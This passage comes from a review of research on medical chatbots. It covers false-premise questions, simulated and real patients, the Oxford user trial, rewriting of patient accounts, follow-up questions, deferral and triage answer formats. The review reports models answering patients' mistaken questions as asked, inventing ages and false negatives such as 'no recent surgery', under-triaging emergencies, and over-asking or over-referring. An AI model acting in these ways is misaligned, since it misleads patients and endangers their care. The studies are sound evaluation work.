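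| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered the question as asked | Still answered when given a list of the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 88 of the 100 replies and answered the original question in 73, so at least 61 replies did both. In the splinter case, it told the woman not to try removing the splinter herself if the toe was red or swollen, then explained how to remove it. Physicians read ten GPT-5 replies that contained a correction and found that the correction took up no more than 5% of the text in three of them.

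For the last column, the team gave the models the list of mistakes that the doctor had corrected. Nearly every reply then addressed at least one of them, but GPT-5 still answered 60% of the questions as asked. A model therefore has to withhold what the patient requested as well as spot the mistake. Sambara and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to equate helpfulness with answering the question.

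Prompting the models to look for false assumptions before replying reduced the share of questions answered as asked by 24 points for Qwen and 22 for Llama, but by only one point for GPT-5. Adding retrieved medical text also reduced this share for all five models, but it made them less likely to correct the patient.

Under the study's strict scoring, a reply that combines a clear warning with instructions fails. Some doctors might think that a patient who is going to dig at her toe regardless should know to use clean tweezers. The study did not test what patients do after reading such replies. It also included only questions that needed redirecting, so a model that challenged every patient would get a perfect score but be very frustrating to use.

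### Conversations with a simulated patient

In conversation, a model can ask for a missing fact. Shreya Johri and colleagues published the CRAFT-MD framework in 2025 to test how well a model does this. Researchers compare the model's diagnosis after questioning a simulated patient with its diagnosis after reading the whole case. Gourabathina and colleagues adapted the framework for their simulated conversations. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes it as assessing whether a system can lead the conversation, take a complete history and reach an accurate diagnosis.

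*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied CRAFT-MD to questions from neurosurgery board exams. Diagnostic accuracy dropped when the models had to gather the facts through conversation. The underlying cases stay the same, so the drop is a fairly direct measure of how much accuracy the models lose by having to ask.

A simulated patient works from the full case and usually has no mistaken beliefs about it. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, GPT-4o mini instead plays a patient who believes one of the wrong answers to a MedQA question, stresses the facts that fit it and minimizes the ones that don't. The contrary facts remain in the conversation, so researchers can study the effect of a patient's beliefs without also removing information.

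### Follow-up questions from real patients

*THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses real exchanges between patients and verified doctors on r/AskDocs. In each of its 2,437 threads, the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a doctor answered every one. Munnangi and Savage tested five models on 238 threads, giving each model the patient's messages in order along with its own earlier answers.

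GPT-4o compared every answer with the doctor's and gave it 100 points if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. To get full marks, an answer had to match the doctor's explanation, next steps and level of urgency, and include any warnings the doctor gave. GPT-5, the strongest model, got full marks for only 41.2% of its answers and 0 for 11.3%.

| Model | First answer | Third answer | Third answer after the doctor's earlier replies |
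|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Every model scored lower on the third answer than on the first. One possible explanation is that a model's early mistakes lead to later ones. To measure this, Munnangi and Savage calculated how often a wrong answer at one turn, t, came before another wrong answer at the next:

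error propagation rate = P(wrong at t + 1 | wrong at t)

For GPT-5 the rate was 38.6%, compared with 6.3% after a correct answer. The paper describes this as a cascade of failures, but the figures don't show that one error caused the next. In a thread about an obscure disease, a model would make several errors in a row even if it answered each question without seeing the earlier ones.

The last column of the table is a better test of whether models' own earlier mistakes caused the decline. For this column, the team replaced each model's earlier answers with the doctor's actual replies. If the mistakes had been the cause, scores should have recovered. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved significantly, by 3.6 points, while GPT-5 lost a further 9 points. Scores seem to decline mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

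Using the doctor's replies also removes a flaw in the main test. The patients had written their follow-ups in response to a doctor, so a question such as "how long should I wait before trying that?" could refer to advice the model had never given. This mismatch can't explain most of the decline, since scores stayed low without it. The reason three models did worse with the doctor's replies is unclear. The doctors averaged 62 words per reply, against 386 for GPT-5, so the models may have copied the doctors' brevity and left out warnings that the scoring required.

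The scores are uncertain because the researchers didn't compare GPT-4o's marks with physicians' ratings, and a brief forum reply is rarely the only good answer. A model also can't earn credit for asking a good question when old threads are replayed, because the patient's next message is already fixed, so testing this requires people who can answer.

### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford ran such a test and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* calls it the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. According to the publisher's release, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual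 sources. The last group, the controls, mostly searched the web.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each included symptoms, medical history and details of the person's life. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one about a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a crippling headache on a night out. Looking down is painful, which is an important clue. The scenario also mentions that he drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, none of which matters much.

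Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. A panel of physicians had agreed on the right answers beforehand. (Accounts differ on how many scenarios each person received. Scimex says ten, while heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* says one.)

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* lists the results:

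| Model given the whole scenario | Identified a relevant condition | Recommended the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% |

People using these models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases and was no worse at choosing the right action.

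VentureBeat reports that the control group was 76% more likely to identify the right condition. That doesn't match the percentages, since 47.0% is only 36% higher than 34.5%. The 76% figure probably compares odds, which exaggerate the difference when read as probabilities.

The models were poor at choosing an action even when given every fact. Llama 3 identified a relevant condition almost every time but recommended the right action less than half the time, which better communication with users could not have fixed. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests a cause in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a republished *New York Times* report. She says models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, with far less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make in practice.

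The trial shows that these chatbots were no improvement on people's usual sources. It didn't compare them with no help at all, because the control group could look things up. It therefore can't test the claim by Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who told NPR that advice from AI tools is "substantially better than nothing", as KIOS reported.

### Where the right answers were lost

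Results for GPT-4o suggest that much information is lost both when users describe a case to the model and when it replies to them. When GPT-4o read the whole scenario, it identified a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. When people described the scenario to it, it suggested one in 65.7% of conversations, about 29 percentage points lower. The users' final answers included a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases, a further drop of at least 31 points.

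One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, sometimes caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway. The participant didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer. The missing details made gallstones harder to identify, but fatty meals often trigger gallstone pain, so a doctor would probably have asked where it hurt.

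The two headache conversations at the start of this report also came from this trial. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds that both users told GPT-4o about a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the headache came on "suddenly", and GPT-4o told that user that it was an emergency and to get help. The other called it only a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine, although the case was the same emergency.

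The second user left out not only the headache's severity but also its sudden onset, which is one of the main signs of bleeding around the brain. But a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, so GPT-4o's advice was unsafe even on the information it had. It should have asked how quickly the headache began and treated the case as urgent until the user answered. The example is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because each conversation was run only once.

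CNA reports that about half the mistakes appeared to come from users, who left out information or failed to mention the most relevant symptoms. That estimate is probably rough, because the team inspected only 30 conversations by hand. In the same report, Bean questions whether users should bear the responsibility, since they can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. Doctors learn to ask about relevant symptoms rather than expect patients to know which ones to mention.

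The losses between the chatbot's reply and the user's answer have received less attention, though for GPT-4o they were at least as large. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, according to The Decoder, while users gave 1.33, of which only about a third were right. A shorter list is less likely to include a correct condition, so some loss was inevitable. But users also had little basis for choosing. The University of Oxford explains that the replies often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, by a general practitioner who worked on the trial, adds that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when a chatbot mentioned it.

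### Simulated users did better than real ones

The Oxford team repeated the test with language models playing the participants. The team told each simulated patient to put the scenario into everyday language, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. Each simulated patient then talked to one of the same three chatbots and gave a final answer.

The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, at least 26 percentage points more than the real users. The chatbots achieved 94.9% when given the full scenarios, so a conversation in lay language seems to reduce accuracy even with a cooperative partner.

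Several differences between simulated patients and real people could explain this. A simulated patient can refer back to the whole scenario in every message and take in all of a long reply. It can also use medical knowledge to choose between the chatbot's suggestions, despite instructions not to. A person skims the reply and may settle on the explanation that sounds most familiar.

This makes good scores on CRAFT-MD and similar tests less reassuring. These tests can show that a chatbot fails to ask for important facts, and a chatbot that fails with a simulated patient will probably fail with a real one. But a good score may depend largely on how well the simulated patient communicates.

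### Objections to the trial

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI research at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* that people may describe made-up scenarios differently from their own health problems. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone in pain knows where it hurts, can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. But the participants had a complete, doctor-written account to copy from. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user-experience specialist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain would not write a very good prompt.

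The set-up also differed from ordinary use. As The Decoder notes, the team connected to the models through programming interfaces instead of consumer apps such as ChatGPT. The models had no background instructions on how to behave with patients, and none was a reasoning model. A well-designed health app could perform better with the same underlying model.

The most common objection is that the study tested old models. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it had retired the model in the study and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. It cited internal data showing that they make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, and said they are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The sixfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate. The trial's GP co-author replied in Gavi that studies of triage with newer models suggest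 the same problems remain, but didn't name the studies.

No one appears to have repeated the trial with real users and models from 2026, so neither side can settle the matter. The objection is reasonable, since newer models may well ask better questions, which would help people who don't know what to mention. Better questions alone would not help users who chose a different condition after the chatbot had named the right one.

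## Rewriting, broader training data and follow-up questions as remedies

Each remedy addresses only some of the ways patients' messages differ from exam text. A spelling corrector could repair the chest-pain message with typos, but not the one that leaves out the knee operation. Rewriting the woman's long account of lost work and hospital bills as a short vignette could make the operation easier for a model to find. Training on more varied text might help with unfamiliar wording of any kind. None of these can supply a fact she never mentioned, so a chatbot has to ask her for it or send her to someone who will.

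### Word lists and spelling correctors

Before language models, software for health questions mostly matched words, so a patient who typed an everyday term could miss pages that used the medical one. Researchers therefore compiled consumer health vocabularies, which pair the two. *Development of a Consumer Health Vocabulary by Mining Health Forum Texts* traces such work back to 1998. The open-access Consumer Health Vocabulary grew to 152,338 terms, according to *Ranking Medical Terms to Support Expansion of Lay Language Resources*, and links, for example, "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". People had to check the entries, and *Term Identification Methods for Consumer Health Vocabulary Development* (Zeng, Tse and colleagues, 2007) describes a review of 1,893 candidate terms that produced 753 consumer terms. The open-access vocabulary was last updated in 2011, according to *An automated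 method to enrich consumer health vocabularies using GloVe word embeddings*, so it lacks newer terms such as "long covid".

Replacing everyday words with medical terms didn't always improve search results. Plovnick and Zeng (2004), in *Reformulation of Consumer Health Queries with Professional Terminology*, took 16 search queries from patients and visitors at a Boston hospital and replaced everyday terms with official ones. They ran both versions on Google and on MedlinePlus, a US government health site. The official term gave a larger share of relevant results in 15 of 36 comparisons, a smaller share in 7, and the same share in 14. One person had typed "flat head" to learn about a baby's skull shape. Only 2 of the first 30 Google results for that phrase were relevant, and some of the others were about screwdrivers. The official term, "plagiocephaly", gave 25 relevant results. But replacing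 "petit mal seizure" with the official "epilepsy, absence" made the results worse.

Other researchers worked on spelling. Kilicoglu, Fiszman and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.61 in *An Ensemble Method for Spelling Correction in Consumer Health Questions* (2015). A later tool, CSpell, also handles mistakes that are real words. The National Library of Medicine's *CSpell, Java 8.0, UTF-8, 2018 Release* (2018) gives examples such as "bowl movement" for "bowel movement" and "early on set deminita" for "early onset dementia". *Spell checker for consumer language (CSpell)* (Lu, Aronson and colleagues, 2019) reports F1 scores of 80.9% for detecting errors and 69.2% for correcting them, so the tool still made many mistakes.

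Today's chatbots already translate much of patients' everyday wording into medical terms without help. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* credits pretraining on forums and question-and-answer sites, where models could learn that "pins and needles" in the arms means paraesthesia. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its explanation is consistent with the CLINIC results, in which everyday wording lowered models' accuracy by at most one point.

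### Five ways to handle a long personal account

Models had much more trouble with long accounts in a patient's own voice. Singh and colleagues measured the drop in performance on 1,000 retold exam cases and compared ways to reduce it. They first tried prompting. They asked the model to reason step by step in one prompt, to ignore the patient's language style, health literacy and cultural framing in another, and to do both in a third.

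They then tried changing the text itself. In the rewriting method, the model first turned the patient's account into a third-person vignette. Its instructions were to keep every symptom, denial, number and remedy, to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. The same model then answered from the vignette without seeing the original account. Extraction worked much the same way, except that the model filled in a fixed form, or schema, with fields such as age, onset, symptoms and medications.

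| Method | Accuracy on clinical versions | Accuracy on patient accounts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extraction into a schema | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewriting as a vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

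These averages cover 11 of the 12 models. Rewriting halved the gap and raised accuracy on patient accounts by 3.9 points. For the shopkeeper with dementia, it increased the number of models that chose the right diagnosis from two to eight on the cultural version and from two to five on the socioeconomic one. The instruction to ignore the patient's voice barely changed accuracy on patient accounts, and it narrowed the gap only because accuracy on the clinical versions fell.

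Rewriting narrowed the gap more than step-by-step reasoning did, but both methods raised accuracy on patient accounts to 58.6%, so a patient would do equally well with either. The gap stayed large with step-by-step reasoning only because it also improved accuracy on the clinical versions. The rewriting result is more useful as evidence about the cause of the gap, since it shows that the models could often extract the facts from an account they had answered wrongly. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

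Some of the gain came from the exam's own question sentence, which the model saw in the second step. A model answering directly often had only the patient's version of it. In the 207 cases where both patient accounts already contained the exam's sentence, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the rest. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, where there is no exam question.

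Extraction closed the gap about as well as rewriting, but it was 7.1 points less accurate overall and did worse in all 11 models. The completed forms kept 72% to 73% of the facts in the patient accounts, while the rewritten vignettes kept 81% to 84%. The form had no field for remedies or exposures, and the team instructed the model to leave out home remedies, so a better form might lose fewer facts. Adding a reasoning agent and a set of medical calculators to the form lowered overall accuracy to 50.8%, below the 57.9% for answering directly.

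The averages exclude OpenBioLLM 8B, which could not reliably follow the rewriting instructions and whose accuracy fell by 37.9 points. Including it changes the average overall effect of rewriting from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 1.2. A hospital would need to check that its own model can rewrite a patient's account before relying on the method.

### Details that the patient never gave

The models often added details despite being instructed not to. In 34% of the rewritten patient accounts, they stated a numerical age that the patient had not given, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. They added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose to 29% of the socioeconomic accounts and 19% of the cultural ones. The rate varied by model, from 5% of patient accounts for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam vignette, so models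 sometimes seem to have memorized it.

They also added stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies", which could be more dangerous than a wrong age. Suppose the chest-pain message leaves out the knee operation, and a model rewriting it adds the false statement "no recent surgery" because vignettes about chest pain usually include it. The model that answers from the vignette then has no reason to ask about an operation, and a clinician who reads only the vignette might not ask either. The pulled-muscle message carries a similar risk, since a model could rewrite "ive pulled a muscle" as a documented muscle strain.

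In a sample the team audited, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point on average, but an invented allergy status or heart rate could decide a particular case. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing only values that appear in the source. A simple program could check the numbers, but negatives would be harder to verify because a patient can deny a symptom in many ways.

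Giving the model both the patient's account and the completed form might also limit the loss of accuracy. When the team did this, accuracy on patient accounts was 56.1%, higher than with either text alone. They did not test the account together with the rewritten vignette.

### Training on varied wording

Developers could instead train models on more kinds of wording, so that no rewriting is needed. The gains from the mixed-register probes are some evidence that this could work, but training the model itself is a harder test.

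*RetiJev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to apply 11 published systems for grading eye disease. A program generated each imaginary patient's findings and calculated the correct grade, and a language model then wrote a clinical note from the findings. The team added reworded notes for the same patients and kept the grades fixed, to train the models to give the same grade regardless of wording. The test set included notes from a family of language models that had written none of the training notes, as well as difficult notes containing clinical shorthand.

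The trained models beat a general model with 27 billion parameters by at least 10.4 points on grading. This is an encouraging sign that they can handle unfamiliar writers, but the training also taught the grading rules, so the gain can't be attributed to varied wording alone. The team discarded any note from which another model could not recover the exact findings. That kept the grades accurate, but it probably removed the vague and confusing wording that makes patient messages difficult. The notes were also written in a clinician's voice rather than a patient's.

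Training on one set of material doesn't always help with another. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about medical images and measured how often rewording a question changed the answer. Targeted fine-tuning of a small model improved consistency more than using a larger model did, but consistency declined on data unlike the training data. In *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), models turned questions about a patient's health record into database queries. Fine-tuning greatly improved the models overall but made them worse on types of record missing from the training set. The models did better on questions phrased as a patient would ask them before fine-tuning, but better on clinicians' phrasing afterwards. A developer who checked only average accuracy would not notice that fine-tuning had helped more with clinicians' phrasing.

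None of these three projects trained a model on people's descriptions of their own symptoms and then tested its advice. They show that training can make models less sensitive to rewording within a familiar task, but they don't show that this training would help the woman with chest pain.

Real consultations would be the most direct training material, but hospitals rarely release them. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that real diagnostic conversations with known outcomes are scarce, and its diagnostic test uses GPT-4o mini to play the patient. Such text protects privacy, but the patient's side is only GPT-4o mini's imitation of how patients write.

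Removing names and dates from real messages solves only part of the privacy problem. A message about a shopkeeper who accused a customer of black magic could identify him to anyone in his town without giving his name. The life story in such a message makes it hard to anonymise as well as hard for a model to handle. Models can also reproduce their training text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Public forum posts are easier to obtain but are an imperfect substitute for private messages.

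### Why a missing fact requires a question

Better reading can't recover what a message doesn't contain. Let K be whether the woman recently had an operation, X her message, and R any rewriting of it. Using mutual information, the measure from the MedPerturb experiment, a standard result in information theory says that

I(K; R) ≤ I(K; X)

Rewriting can preserve the clues about K or lose them, but it cannot add any. A model could guess that a 58-year-old with this kind of chest pain has had surgery, but the guess would come from data about other patients, not from her. The same limit applies when a model answers its own questions. Asking her a question removes the limit because her reply is new information.

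Real users often give the missing facts later. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of how people seek health information from chatbots, describes a person who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and untreatable. The person probably didn't realise that this was relevant to the first answer.

### How much follow-up questions help

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, measured how much accuracy a model could regain by asking. They used Llama 3.3 70B on 469 published cases, and a simulated patient answered from the full record. Their system lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each, drafts several questions, and chooses the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. In its basic form, the value of a question q is

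gain(q) = H(D) − Σ P(a) H(D | a)

H(D) is the entropy of the list of diagnoses, which is high when many are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. The sum covers each possible answer a, weighted by its probability. MedClarify adjusts the calculation so that uncertainty between closely related diseases counts for less than uncertainty between unrelated ones. The basic formula doesn't account for how dangerous a condition is, so a question that separates two common, harmless conditions can score higher than one that checks for a rare, lethal one.

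With every category of clinical information hidden, MedClarify was 26.9 points more accurate than the same model answering immediately, but only 5.7 points more accurate than a version that asked whatever questions it thought of. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking questions at all. However, on one set of cases with only the imaging results hidden, unplanned questions raised accuracy by about 1 point and MedClarify's raised it by 23.7.

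These figures probably overstate what a chatbot could learn from someone at home. Hiding laboratory and imaging results did the most harm. The simulated patient could supply those results when asked, but the woman with chest pain has no scan to report.

Merely telling a model to ask questions can also lower its diagnostic accuracy, as it did in MediQ, an earlier experiment cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026). Yang and Wu let Qwen 3.8 27B choose one hidden fact to reveal and compared the result with revealing a fact at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after the fact it chose (67.6% of the time against 57.1%), but its diagnoses were right about as often (64.8% against 66.7%). This is worrying, although a test with only 105 pairs could have missed a modest benefit.

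### The cost of asking

Asking follow-up questions takes time, even when the questions are well chosen. When it started with almost no information, MedClarify averaged 9.0 questions per case, compared with 9.8 for the version with unplanned questions.

*Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of clinicians' follow-up questions that a model also asked. For one set of cases, clinicians had listed about five questions each and weighted them by importance. Claude Sonnet covered 59% of them by weight when the number of questions was left open (it asked about 10), and 64% when told to ask 20. Adding a medical knowledge graph, a database of links between symptoms and diseases, and some worked examples of difficult cases raised coverage to 77% with 20 questions. Without the graph, coverage stopped improving at around 40 questions, which is too many to ask someone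 with a stabbing pain in the chest. The study didn't test whether the extra coverage led to better diagnoses.

It is not known how many people would give up partway through follow-up questions. Simulated patients answer every question without getting bored or frightened, and Sun and colleagues compared lists of questions without any patient at all. If people who give up are sicker or in more pain than those who finish, the average accuracy of completed conversations would overstate how well the service works.

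For urgent symptoms, a chatbot can limit the harm by giving safe, provisional advice before it asks anything, in case the patient stops replying. It could tell the woman to see a clinician today, then ask about her risk of a clot to find out whether she should go to an emergency department now.

### Deferring to a clinician

Some messages still contain too little information after a question or two, and the safest response may then be to defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu tested whether models defer when they should. They revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in 50 synthetic cases, without telling the model how much was missing. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra could each give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer.

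The models disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when given all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. How cautious a chatbot is with a vague message may therefore depend largely on which model the developer picked.

The team also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask or defer, it gave 78 correct and 30 wrong. The added options prevented some errors but led to others, with a net result of 27 fewer correct diagnoses and 2 fewer wrong ones. That looks worse overall, but the study can't show whether it was, because the cases came with correct diagnoses but no judgment of when a careful doctor would have deferred. Some of the 27 may have been lucky guesses on too little evidence.

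Whether to defer should depend on the harm of a mistake as well as its probability. Let p be the chance of a dangerous condition, L the harm of missing it, and c the cost of a visit to a clinician. A referral is worthwhile when

p × L > c

In the earlier invented figures, the woman who left out her operation had about a 6% chance of a clot. Referring her is worthwhile if missing a clot is more than about 17 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which it clearly is, because a missed clot can kill her. A model that deferred only when it couldn't name the most likely diagnosis would fail to refer her, because the most likely diagnosis is something harmless.

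The wording of the referral matters too. "Please consult a healthcare professional" would count as deferral in most tests, but the patient has already asked whether she can wait for her doctor. A useful reply has to tell her where to go and how soon.

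## How the required answer format changes measured triage errors

Advice about where to seek care and how soon is hard to score. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the new knee to get seen today, and to go straight to an emergency department if she becomes more breathless. If a test offers only "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", the chatbot's advice falls between the two. The same advice then counts as under-triage if the scorer picks the lower level and as correct if the scorer picks the higher one. In 2026, an alarming result about a consumer chatbot led to a dispute that was largely about problems like this.

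### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

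Three physicians assigned each vignette to one of four levels, or to two adjacent levels if both were reasonable:

- A: home monitoring is enough
- B: a doctor's appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours
- D: an emergency department, immediately

The prompt required a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

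In the vignettes where D was the only right answer, ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of 64 replies, an under-triage rate of 51.6%. It also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home, advising them to see a doctor in 64.8% of replies but never to go to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency replies came from just four vignettes, each in 16 variants. Two described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

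| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged replies |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The 16 variants repeat the same clinical facts, so the 51.6% under-triage rate reflects how ChatGPT Health handled two illnesses, mainly asthma, and is weak evidence about emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 replies. Including those replies would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%.

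The asthma replies are still worrying. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health's explanation described this as an early sign that he wasn't ventilating well, but then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, KIOS reported. This criticism is correct about the answer format. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a one-letter answer rules out the hedged advice a chatbot might otherwise give, and they did not test other prompts. But they argue that results would probably be worse in real use, because patients leave out information. The Oxford trial supports them on that point, although a chatbot in ordinary use can also ask for the missing information.

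One of their findings doesn't depend on the letters. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared with all 16 replies when the message gave only symptoms, but with none when it also gave normal test results.

### A forced letter on new cases

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* describes two studies of how much the test contributed to such results. In the first, a team based at Macquarie University in Sydney gave 17 new cases to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models wrote the cases to a physician's specifications.

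The models answered patient-style messages once under the exam-style rules and once with no rules. Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned each free-text answer to one of the four triage levels. Accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them, a gain of 6.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Claude Sonnet gained 14.7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6. Removing the rules may not account for all of the gain, because the team also removed the background instructions that told each model to act as a health assistant.

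A test on one asthma case was better controlled because it changed only the answer format. Each model answered 25 times in each format.

| Model | Emergency care recommended, forced letter | Emergency care recommended, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
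| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models therefore scored between 0% and 24% on a case where they recommended emergency care every time in their own words. But requiring a letter answer did not always lower scores, even for asthma. With a very brief patient message, all five models chose the emergency letter in all five runs. With a fuller patient message, Claude Opus 4.6 answered incorrectly in all five runs.

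An earlier version of the paper reported only this first study and attributed the triage errors to the answer format rather than the models. The team has since narrowed the title and withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage, because the second study found the opposite.

### The original cases in four formats

The second study used only the reference variant of each of the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test, which had no obstacle to care and no remark from a friend. It tested six models, with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 replacing GPT-5.2. A physician compared the patient-style versions with the originals, and the team replaced eight rewrites that had changed the content or its apparent urgency.

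| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Patient-style messages with free-text answers, which had beaten the exam format in the first study, now scored lowest. The loss appeared only when the two were combined. The same messages produced the best score when the models had to answer with a letter, and switching to free-text answers barely changed accuracy on the original wording.

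These differences are small. The 3.1-point gap is about two cases in 60, and ranged by model from a loss of 9.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a gain of 0.8 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The differences on the four emergency vignettes were much larger. The next table shows how many of 12 answers recommended going to an emergency department now, and gives both counts where the two adjudicators disagreed.

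| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient-style message, letter | Patient-style message, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 | 12 | 3 or 6 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 12 | 7 or 8 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The models gave about 22 fewer correct answers out of 720 with patient-style free text than with the original prompt, and these four emergency vignettes accounted for about 16 of them.

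The 50.0% is close to the original 51.6%, but the errors are different. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the symptom-only DKA case, while the adjudicators judged that the six models often under-triaged it in free text.

The 16.7% doesn't refute the original figure either, because it excludes the variants with a friend's remark. In a smaller test of the original prompt, the team ran all 16 variants of the symptom-only DKA case. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency department in all eight variants without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. ChatGPT Health answered only one of the 16 symptom-only asthma variants correctly, and that was the reference variant, so a comparison limited to reference variants overstates its accuracy on that case.

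### Turning prose into a letter

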